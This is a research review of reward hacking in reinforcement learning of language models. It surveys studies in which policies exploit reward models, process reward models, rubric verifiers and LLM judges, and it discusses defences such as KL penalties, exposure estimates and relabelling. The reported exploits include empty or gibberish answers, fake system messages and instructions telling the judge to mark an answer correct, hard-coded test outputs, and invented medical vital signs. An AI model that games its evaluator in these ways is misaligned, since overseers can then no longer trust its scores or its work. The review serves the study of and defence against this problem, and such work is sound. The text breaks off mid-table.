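In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove how a reward model's average error on a data distribution relates to the regret of a policy trained against that model. Regret is how much true quality the policy gives up compared with the best possible policy. If the data give every possible action some probability, a low enough error guarantees low regret, but how low it must be depends on the data. For any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can reach that error and still lead to a policy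 with high regret. This can happen when some bad policy mostly takes actions that are rare in the data. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. This is a worst-case result, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary training produces such a reward model.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a bound that shows what a test leaves out. If training reaches the exact optimum under a KL penalty of weight β, then

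regret ≤ C × V / (2β)

Here V is the variance of the evaluator's error on the test outputs, and C is roughly the largest factor by which optimisation makes any output more common than it was in the test. A test measures only V. If training raises an output's frequency from 1 in 10,000 to half of everything the policy writes, C is at least 5,000, and even a tiny V guarantees little about the evaluator's error on the policy's outputs. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a similar amplification factor from the mismatch between the policy's outputs and the reward model's training data.

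Dandapanthula and colleagues gave a language model trivia questions after a user had said they believed a wrong answer, and the model repeated that answer only 3.1% of the time. They calculated that optimising the model against a judge that rewards agreement with the user would raise the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with labels on 256 of the model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were right and provided no information about the flaw. When the 256 labels were instead aimed at answers that optimisation might favour, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

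In another experiment, they used a judge that scored medical notes for completeness and gave credit for recorded vital signs. They revised its instructions using eight ordinary notes, then trained a model against it. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, while the original judge's completeness score went up. Another language model served as the independent reference for quality, since physicians could not review thousands of notes.

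Accuracy is also a poor predictor of which reward model will work best in training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model to measure true quality. They tried several versions of ranking accuracy, including ones designed to ignore harmless mistakes. The correlation between ranking accuracy and the improvement in true quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

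Part of the reason is that some errors do no harm. An overrated answer that still scores below the policy's average doesn't usually become more common. Some errors even help. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best output had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. The policy initially produced the mediocre output more often than the best one, so it stalled on the mediocre output. When the researchers wrongly scored that output at −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

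They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable outputs hardly affect training, because an output's influence is proportional to its probability. This guarantee weakens exponentially as training goes on, so it need not conflict with the 1-in-10,000 example. A rare error that is harmless in a short run may still ruin a long one, or a search through 10,000 samples.

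### High scores for bad answers

Process reward models score each step of a solution, not just the final answer, so they might be harder to fool. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Under Attack*. They used ordinary GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward.

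| Process reward model | Reward during training | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Never above about 4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

The Qwen model is designed to find the first wrong step, so Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The policy ended up writing a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stopping. That sentence contains no mathematical mistake, so it got full marks.

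The policy trained against Skywork wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To measure the effect of style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it can't have come mainly from correct reasoning either, because the policy solved so few problems.

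A policy this small can solve few AIME problems, so it had few correct solutions to learn from. A stronger policy might have improved at mathematics as its score rose. Even so, a reward model that gives full marks to an empty promise would still be flawed.

Tiwari and colleagues had already tested the Qwen model by searching for strings of up to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that would raise its scores for flawed solutions. The scores went down instead. Ordinary training against the same model then reached a perfect score in under 100 steps, which shows that an evaluator that resists one method of search can still be exploited by another.

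Zhang and colleagues searched for exploits that no reader could mistake for a good answer, in a reward model that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. A language model wrote answers, a fixed rule replaced each token with another, and the reward model scored the resulting gibberish. They used GRPO to train the language model to raise this score, which required no access to the reward model's weights.

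| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 |
| Scrambled answers before training | −18.15 |
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 |
| Scrambled answers after training | +43.78 |

After training, all 800 of the scrambled answers that Zhang and colleagues tested scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. One was supposed to be a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, but consisted largely of repeated programming terms and scraps of different languages. If we read the scores as Bradley-Terry rewards, the average lead of 26 points means a person would choose GPT-5's answer less than once in 200 billion comparisons. With a reward model built on Qwen, about 93% of the scrambled answers scored higher than GPT-5's.

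Random tokens score badly, so the reward model doesn't give high scores to all nonsense. It overrates particular patterns that are almost impossible to produce by chance, and an accuracy test would be very unlikely to find them. The training run found them using only the scores. However, Zhang and colleagues designed the scrambling rule to push the search outside normal language, and they switched off the KL penalty. An ordinary policy starts out writing fluent text and would be unlikely to find the same patterns.

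### Stronger verifiers

A stronger evaluator should make fewer mistakes and so give a policy less to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. A language model called the verifier decided which items an answer satisfied, and the reward was the weighted share of items satisfied. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in training.

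Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the rubric items the policy had just started getting credit for. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

| Verifier | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

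With the weak verifier, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the score of the policy trained with this verifier peaked at step 200, and the policy had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier kept its improvement to the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier in much the same way as the main policy, which had 7 billion.

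The strong verifier clearly reduced exploitation, but at least 15% of the new credits were still wrong by the panel's standard. Some of these may be the panel's own mistakes, since the strong verifier did about as well as the panel's members in a separate comparison with human experts. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, so some of the gap between the verifiers could be due to chance differences between training runs.

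Even if a verifier applied every item correctly, the rubric itself can be a bad measure of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from before and after training with the strong verifier on medical questions. The panel favoured the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but favoured the original policy on 78.4% when it judged the answers without it. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers scored about 1 point higher for completeness, but about 3 points lower for conciseness and 0.9 lower for factual correctness.

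This probably happened because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, while only about 9% depended on an answer being correct or leaving something out. The policy could collect most of the reward by writing longer answers that mentioned more things, and more of what it wrote was false.

Even rare errors can also come up many times in a large training run. The medical run covered 12,519 prompts, with 16 answers to each prompt in each of five passes, or about a million answers. An error that affected 1 answer in 10,000 would come up about 100 times even if training did nothing to make it more common.

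### What a KL penalty does

A KL penalty discourages the policy from using exploits but doesn't change the scores the reward model gives them. An exploit that starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 reaches even odds once the reward model overrates it by about 9.2β, according to the earlier formula for the penalised policy. Later training with a weaker penalty can therefore expose errors that a stronger one had kept in check.

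Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The policy settled closer to its starting point, but at any given distance true quality was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early may still prevent the fall in quality after the peak, but it requires knowing roughly where the peak is, which the reward model's score doesn't show.

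The right distance depends on how much data the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for the best achievable gain in true quality:

gain ≈ constant × √min(ln M, K)

M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data, and K is the KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows. Once K exceeds ln M, moving further from the starting policy brings no more benefit and risks exploitation. Aouad and colleagues tested how quality depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and found that peak quality closely followed √ln M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √ln M by only 40%.

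Whether a KL penalty can work depends on how extreme the reward model's errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are not rare enough. Suppose the starting policy writes an answer overrated by 1,000 points once in a million times. Writing it once in a hundred times instead raises the average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only 0.08. If the answer is overrated by a million points and the starting policy writes it once in a trillion times, the policy can gain the same 10 points with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. A policy can therefore get an enormous reward while staying extremely close to the starting model and being no better than it.

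In Kwa and colleagues' model, relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. They examined two reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. But they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and the decline that Gao and colleagues measured also suggests that they are not.

The penalty protects best against outputs that the starting model would almost never write. When Kwa and colleagues searched for strings with high rewards, the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added about 13 units of KL and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Gibberish like Zhang and colleagues' would probably add a similarly large amount of KL for an ordinary policy. Fluent exploits add much less. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, in all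 their runs, and the policy still learned to write long answers that received undeserved credit.

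## Which flaws in a model judge a training run finds

A policy earns rewards only for answers it writes, so if a judge would give full marks to a kind of bad answer that the policy never writes, training will neither exploit nor reveal that flaw. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether developers can tell before training which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first.

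Their judges are language models that compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct answer. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of degenerate answer, or patterns. Some are empty or meaningless, such as a lone symbol or a string of random characters. Many only claim to be correct, in plain words, in another language or wrapped in formatting code. Others address the judge, with a fake system message or an instruction to mark the answer right. One is a few words that introduce reasoning and then stop, much like the sentence in the previous section that earned full marks from a process reward model.

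### Exposure

How often a pattern earns a reward depends on how often the policy writes it and how often the judge accepts it. Exposure is the product of the two. Lyu and colleagues express it as the number of rewards a pattern can expect in one training step:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers showing the pattern × false-positive rate

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers in each training step. Pattern A appears in 2% of them and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, so the policy gets 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1, rewards a step from A. Pattern B appears in 0.5% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so the policy gets about 1.2 rewards a step from B. Training should reinforce A first because the policy collects rewards for it almost three times as fast, even though someone who tested only the judge would call B the worse flaw.

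Lyu and colleagues couldn't test this idea on an ordinary policy, because only 19 of the 174,760 answers sampled from their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model showed any of the 14 patterns. So they first fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4% in the third. This changed how often the policy wrote each pattern without changing the judge.

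They then measured how often each version wrote each pattern and how often each judge accepted it, and recorded the exposures before training began. The 36 main runs used seven judges with between 0.5 and 35 billion parameters. Each run lasted 300 steps of GRPO, with eight answers to each of 32 problems per step and no KL penalty. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A hidden rule-based checker compared the final answers with the correct ones but did not affect training.

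Every ten steps, the policy answered each of 100 problems that were not in the training set twice. Lyu and colleagues measured the share of answers that showed a given pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited once this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

### Which patterns the policies exploited

Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs, and was the one the policy wrote most often in only two. In five, it ranked first on neither measure.

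The false-positive rate is still useful. When one pattern that a policy exploited and one that it didn't are drawn at random from the 24 runs with the four main judges, the false-positive rate alone ranks the exploited one higher about 94% of the time, compared with about 97% for exposure. A test of the judge can therefore rule out most patterns, but it is much worse at choosing between the serious candidates.

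The 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent runs. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained six more policies, each from its own starting point. They seeded only two patterns at a time, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs in which the pattern with the higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two components. In four runs, the policy wrote one pattern about four to six times as often as the other, but the judge accepted it less often. In the other two, the policy wrote one pattern slightly less often, but the judge accepted it three times as often. The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs.

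Higher exposure also meant earlier exploitation. In the main runs, a pattern collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it met the threshold, and the number of steps this took was roughly

281 / exposure^1.03

That gives about 88 steps for pattern A above and about 230 for pattern B. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 met the threshold in any of the main runs.

### Hard problems

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 didn't spread.

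Under GRPO, a pattern gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. If f is the pattern's false-positive rate and q is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, the pattern's expected advantage is roughly

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones. A pattern with a false-positive rate of 61% therefore has an expected advantage of about +1.0 on hard problems and slightly less than zero on easy ones, where the judges accept honest answers about as often. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this advantage by how often the policy wrote the pattern, the product separated exploited patterns from the rest even better than exposure did. But the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty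 may not be the only reason for the contrast.

### A more accurate judge with a worse flaw

Other researchers had made one of the judges, R1-Distill-Verifier, by fine-tuning another judge, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, to check mathematics answers.

| | DeepSeek base model | R1-Distill-Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| Accepts a lone bracket | 13% | 63% |
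| Accepts an introduction with no reasoning after it | 37% | 61% |
| Hard-problem runs with exploitation | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fine-tuning improved the judge on the answers people normally test but made it worse on answers that almost nobody writes. A developer choosing between the original and fine-tuned judges by accuracy would have picked the fine-tuned one, which policies exploited more often.

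An accurate judge isn't necessarily easy to exploit. Another judge, xVerify, was 98.5% accurate and accepted none of the patterns on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Size doesn't determine robustness either. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model released in 2026 accepted a lone bracket on 85% of problems, while a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from the same year accepted no pattern on more than 1.5%.

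### Blocking one pattern

A developer who finds a flaw can add a rule that rejects the pattern. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four of the runs with one pattern blocked.

In two of the runs, the researchers blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which a developer might well choose after testing the judge. The policy still exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited. The policy then exploited a different one, after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

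In three of the four runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern would come first. In the fourth, the pattern with the highest remaining exposure had a false-positive rate of 30%, but the judge was accepting 26% of the policy's answers anyway, so the pattern had almost no advantage and another one spread instead.

A milder flaw can also clear the way for a more serious one without any repair. The table returns to patterns A and B.

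| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the starting policy's answers | 2% | 0.5% |
| False-positive rate | 61% | 90% |
| Expected advantage when the judge accepts 22% of all answers | +0.94 | +1.64 |
| Expected advantage when the judge accepts 61% of all answers | 0 | +0.59 |

Early in training, both patterns do better than the average answer, and A spreads first because the policy writes it four times as often. Once nearly every answer follows A, the judge accepts about 61% of all answers. A then no longer does better than the average answer, but B still does, so training shifts the policy towards B. Lyu and colleagues ran four experiments with pairs like this. In three, the second pattern met the threshold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. In the fourth, the policy had stopped writing the second pattern by then, and the first one stayed.

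Reversing a single preference stops the trader in the money pump, but after a single pattern is blocked in a judge, the model may just earn the reward with another. A broader repair may work better than rules that each cover one pattern, like those of Lyu and colleagues. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents an agent benchmark, trained an agent against the benchmark's own judge. The agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its messages, which the judge wrongly accepted. *Gaia2* then added a general check for any message in an odd style, and saw no further reward hacking in follow-up experiments.

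### Flaws that accompany good or bad work

The patterns in these experiments replace the answer, but many real biases concern a feature of an otherwise normal answer, such as its tone. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases of this kind in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature. The four features were particular words, good wishes, praise for the answer itself, and a set format. The first judge's score alone served as the measure of true quality.

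For each feature, Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. They considered exploitation to have begun at the step when the bonus had clearly inflated the average reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
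| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | Set format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Good wishes | | Never |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health | Good wishes | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Set format | | Never |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature is in good answers and in bad ones during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. If 10% of good answers and 17% of bad ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.10/0.90) / (0.17/0.83), or 0.54.

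Within each task, features with a higher ratio took hold earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, rewarding those answers also makes the feature more common. When it appears mostly in bad answers, the policy tends to lose on quality what it gains from the bonus. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is six single runs, and the feature with the highest ratio overall was not the first to take hold. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two features the policy never exploited were too rare in those tasks, but they didn't test this.

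The bonus for self-praise took the policy longest to find and did the most damage. On a separate health test, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. That was the worst result among the three features it exploited on health questions. Self-praise also did the most harm to instruction following. A run of 300 steps, the length Lyu and colleagues used, would have ended before self-praise took hold on either task.

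*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link with good work in a simpler setting. The checker marked arithmetic answers correctly, except that it also accepted anything containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of mostly correct solutions, but when it was "python", the policy wrote something that looked like a program and then gave an arbitrary number. Accuracy was 85.6% with a faultless checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty evaluators.

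Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases. Phrases that were common at the start affected training whether they tended to appear in correct or wrong answers. A rare phrase could still spread if it tended to appear in correct answers, but if it tended to appear in wrong ones, it became even rarer and did no harm. Low exposure can therefore prevent exploitation as well as delay it, because ordinary rewards for good work may remove the pattern from the policy's answers before training reinforces it. The flaw would then remain in the checker, unexploited.

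### Mistakes shared across problems

Exposure also doesn't account for what a policy learns on one problem and carries over to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) isolated this effect with a tiny model trained on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The accepted wrong answer was different for every problem in one version of the experiment and the same for all 64 in another. The checker's error rate was the same in both versions.

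Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. After training, that share averaged 2.5% when each problem accepted a different wrong answer and 16% when they all accepted the same one. A wrong answer that one problem rewards is rejected on the other 63, and each rejection makes the model less likely to write it on any problem. A wrong answer that every problem rewards is never rejected, so training doesn't discourage it. A shared flaw doesn't always grow, though, as the results with a shared wrong answer ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. The difference still matters for repairs. Li and colleagues compared two patches that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting accuracies differed by up to 38 percentage points. It is better to fix mistakes that the model already makes on many problems.

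When an evaluator's flaws have nothing in common, training can leave them in place without spreading them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on short Python problems, using a real test set with about three tests per problem. Some wrong programs pass those tests. The share of rewards that went to these programs was at its long-run level almost from the first step, and it didn't grow over 400 steps or in a continuation to 800. The flaws inflated the reward by about 8 percentage points throughout. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had no general trick to learn. Zhang also trained models with about 100 tests per problem, and they did only 0.2 percentage points better on new problems.

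In 325 training runs on programming problems, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026, *SimHack*) recorded the point at which at least half of a policy's answers exploited a loophole. The results are consistent with this account, but they also show that the starting policy isn't the only factor. Policies that used the loophole more often at the start didn't always reach that point sooner. The order of the problems mattered a great deal, and policies tended to reach it earlier when easy problems came first, perhaps because correct answers were then scarce later in training.

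In one setup, a program needed to pass only the example tests to earn a reward. Among the programs that did so, ordinary wrong programs were fairly common and programs with hard-coded expected outputs were much rarer, but the hard-coded ones came to dominate. Hard-coding may have spread because it works on any problem, whereas an ordinary bug usually works on only one.

### Exploitation without seeding

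No policy in Lyu and colleagues' three unseeded runs exploited the judge in 300 steps, even though it was the most vulnerable one. This is because the 14 patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, the patterns together would have earned less than 0.03 rewards a step.

The winning patterns in the main runs needed a few hundred rewards. At 0.03 rewards a step, 400 rewards would take over 13,000 steps. Lyu and colleagues' timing formula gives a lower figure, about 10,400 steps, because it allows for a pattern becoming more common as training reinforces it. Both figures are extrapolations from runs of 300 steps. Any one pattern would probably take longer, since the 0.03 covers all the patterns and assumes a judge that accepts everything. Egashira and colleagues' rare phrases suggest that some patterns would disappear first. But 13,000 steps of 256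 answers come to about 3.4 million answers, only three or four times as many as in the medical training run described in the previous section, so a large run may find a flaw that looks out of reach in a small experiment.

Other policies have exploited judges much sooner without any seeding. In one run that Gupta and Joshi review, 94% of the policy's answers turned into an introduction with no reasoning after it. In another study they cover, 5 of 10 runs on a set of mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. The chance of finding a flaw evidently differs a lot between policies and training setups, so low exposure measured on one policy doesn't show that another policy's exposure will be low.

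Gupta and Joshi conclude that how much harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can learn to produce it. In one experiment they describe, researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, and the policy still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with about 76% when the rewards were correct. The errors had no pattern for the policy to learn. A flaw that rewards one recognisable kind of answer can ruin training even if it occurs much less often.

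The exploits can also be ordinary. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose weak verifier gave more undeserved credit as training went on, sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by type. In 36% of them, the verifier gave credit for meeting only part of a requirement. In 35% it inferred something the answer didn't say, and in 29% it accepted a loose match. These proportions barely changed during training. The weak verifier made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Any policy writes vague and incomplete answers from the start, so flaws of this kind have high exposure even without seeding.

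### Whether more capable policies search more widely

A policy can exploit a flaw only if it can produce the kind of answer the judge wrongly rewards. When Wang and colleagues asked their policy directly for each of the four features, it produced the set format only 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. The set format also spread most slowly once exploitation had begun. A more capable policy can write more kinds of answers, so it should be able to exploit more of a judge's flaws.

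Some results in Gupta and Joshi's review suggest this. On one set of logic puzzles, models took shortcuts more often when they reasoned for longer. In another study, policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used to check them. These answers won 89.6% of the time in a creative-writing comparison.

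A capable policy also has less reason to use an exploit if it can earn the reward honestly. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a reward that a model can collect either by making a claim that nobody checks or by producing evidence that a program can verify. Models that were better at producing the evidence bluffed less, whereas earlier work with other rewards had found that more capable policies exploited those rewards more. The contrast between hard and easy problems in Lyu and colleagues' runs has a similar explanation. This protection is limited, because under GRPO a policy learns nothing from problems it always solves. To keep a strong policy improving, developers have to give it problems it often fails, and on those an exploit again has a large advantage.

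A policy's size alone made little difference to how far it exploited Mahmoud and colleagues' weak verifier. But the largest policy had only 32 billion parameters, which is small compared with current commercial models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used one with more than 32 billion parameters.

Exposure might also work less well for stronger policies. Lyu and colleagues calculate it by sampling the starting policy and counting patterns from a fixed list. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 samples almost certainly has an exposure below 0.2, which is reassuring if the policy finds exploits only by chance. But a policy that can reason about how a judge will read its answer might find exploits that way, including ones that aren't on the list.

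Developers can widen the search without changing the policy by sampling more answers for each problem. In Deng and colleagues' runs, this could make exploitation start earlier, since a rare exploit has more chances to turn up and earn its first reward.

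## Retraining the evaluator on the exploits that were found

A fixed evaluator is easy to exploit, but developers can retrain it on human labels of the policy's latest answers. The policy's search for reward then becomes useful, because it exposes flaws that an accuracy test would miss. This is the strongest reason to expect pressure from the policy to repair evaluators, since the exploits supply the training data.

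### The relabelling loop

1. Train the policy against the current reward model for a limited number of steps.
2. Collect a sample of the new policy's answers.
3. Ask people to compare them, without showing them the scores.
4. Add the comparisons to the old data and retrain the reward model.
5. Resume training the policy against the new reward model, and repeat.

Suppose, as before, that an exploit scores 4 and an ordinary answer scores 1. With that 3-point lead, the reward model predicts that people will choose the exploit 95% of the time. But when people compare the two, they choose the ordinary answer nine times out of ten. The Bradley-Terry scores that fit these choices put the ordinary answer ahead by ln 9, or about 2.2 points. After retraining, the exploit scores below an ordinary answer, and the policy learns to stop writing it.

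The loop also makes rare flaws easier to find. A sample of 1,000 answers will probably miss an exploit that the starting policy writes once in 10,000 answers. Once training has raised the exploit to half of all answers, a sample of the same size will contain about 500 examples, though by then the exploit is also doing the most damage. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that labels are more useful when they cover the answers that training favours.

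A more cautious developer can change the last step by returning the policy to a checkpoint from before it learned the exploit and training it again with the corrected reward model. The final policy then retains no behavior learned from the faulty rewards. This repeats a lot of training, and the amount repeated would be a fair measure of how exploitable the reward model is.

This works only if people recognise the exploit. If they prefer it too, their labels reinforce the evaluator's mistake. In an essay on vulnerable AI systems, Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI mentions a real case in which training on human feedback produced a policy that fooled the people judging it by only appearing to grasp an object.

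### Whether labels can keep up

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave (2023) doubts that repeatedly retraining the evaluator on discovered exploits is enough. Many plans for making AI safe use a helper system, such as a reward model, to train a main system. When the helper supplies the rewards, training encourages the main system to exploit it. Retraining gives the helper a chance to recover, but the main system may find exploits faster than people can label them. Gleave adds that repeatedly retrained reward models still give high scores to gibberish, so developers have to add a KL penalty.

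Optimists reply that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the current policy writes and those it might write before the next labels arrive, not about gibberish. It also may not matter if the policy finds exploits faster than people can label them, since the developer can pause training to wait for labels. On this view, poor robustness just makes training less efficient, because developers need more labels to get the same improvement. They have good commercial reasons to reduce that number. A model doesn't have to be clever to exploit a reward model this way, so developers will probably encounter the problem early, while it is still easy to study.

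On the pessimistic view, the number of labels needed might grow too fast for people to collect them. Suppose there are 20 stylistic tricks that each raise an answer's score without improving it, and a policy can use any combination of them. If the reward model can learn from a few labels that a trick is worthless wherever it appears, people need to correct only 20 mistakes. If it learns only that one particular combination is bad, there are 2²⁰ combinations to correct, or about a million. With ten tricks, there would be 10 mistakes to correct in the first case and 1,024 combinations in the second. The dispute is largely about which case is closer to the truth.

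| | Optimists expect | Pessimists expect |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed for further progress | Fewer as models improve | Many more as tasks get harder |
| Effect of training on known exploits | Protection against similar ones too | The policy moves on to others |
| Larger and more accurate reward models | Less need for special defences | Robustness still lags behind accuracy |

Experience with adversarial training, searching for exploits and training on them, partly supports the pessimists. Researchers found in 2013 that tiny alterations to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. Gleave reports that almost a decade later, one of the best defences could guarantee a correct label for 77.8% of images if the alteration was very small. For alterations three times as large, which people still couldn't see, it could do so for 54.6%. The best ordinary classifiers correctly labelled 91% of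 unaltered images. Language models and Go programs have also stayed exploitable after adversarial training.

Some defences only looked effective. In one experiment Gleave describes, adversarially trained networks resisted the usual attacks but still failed on examples built to fool a different network.

The loop's problem is a little easier than these comparisons suggest. An image classifier has to withstand any alteration an attacker chooses after training is over, whereas a developer training a policy against a reward model can read the policy's answers and stop training if they go wrong. If people can judge the answers reliably, the worst likely outcome is a policy that moves from one exploit to the next and never becomes useful, which wastes money but isn't especially dangerous.

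The disagreement is more serious when people can't judge the answers. To train a policy beyond human ability, developers would probably need longer training runs, while reliable labels would become scarcer and more expensive. They would then have to rely more on the evaluator while being less able to correct it. One possible solution is an evaluator that flags unfamiliar answers and passes them to a slower, more careful process. Flagging these answers should be easier than scoring every answer correctly, but detecting adversarial examples is also an unsolved problem.

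Gleave allows that money could help. In 2023, few people were losing large sums to weaknesses in AI systems. If much of the economy came to depend on vulnerable AI, Gleave expects that spending on robustness could match today's total spending on information security. Cryptography is a hopeful precedent. For decades codebreakers kept defeating new ciphers, including the Data Encryption Standard of 1975, which was broken in 1999. Its successor, adopted in 2001, still seemed secure when Gleave wrote.

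Gleave gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before transformative AI, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. "Solved" meant only that nobody could exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. A system that someone could trick into giving away 10% more in a trade would still pass, so this standard allows a limited kind of money pump. In the outcome he considered most likely, money and research fix the weakness too late to protect the evaluators that train the first transformative systems.

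### Training on artificial exploits

Some of a reward model's mistakes can be corrected without new labels. Scrambling a few letters in an answer or adding an unrelated sentence shouldn't improve it, so if the score rises, the reward model is wrong. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used this idea to train reward models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They automatically altered answers in the training data and penalised the reward model whenever an altered answer scored above the original. They also trained it to keep its rankings under small shifts to its internal representation of the text.

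To test the 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers took answers that people had rejected and edited them step by step, keeping the edits that raised the score. This attack succeeded if, within 512 steps, the edited answer scored higher than the one people preferred. Inserting a sentence counted as a successful attack if it raised the score of a good answer by any amount.

| Attack | Success after ordinary training | Success after adversarial training | Average steps, before and after |
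|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98, 276 |
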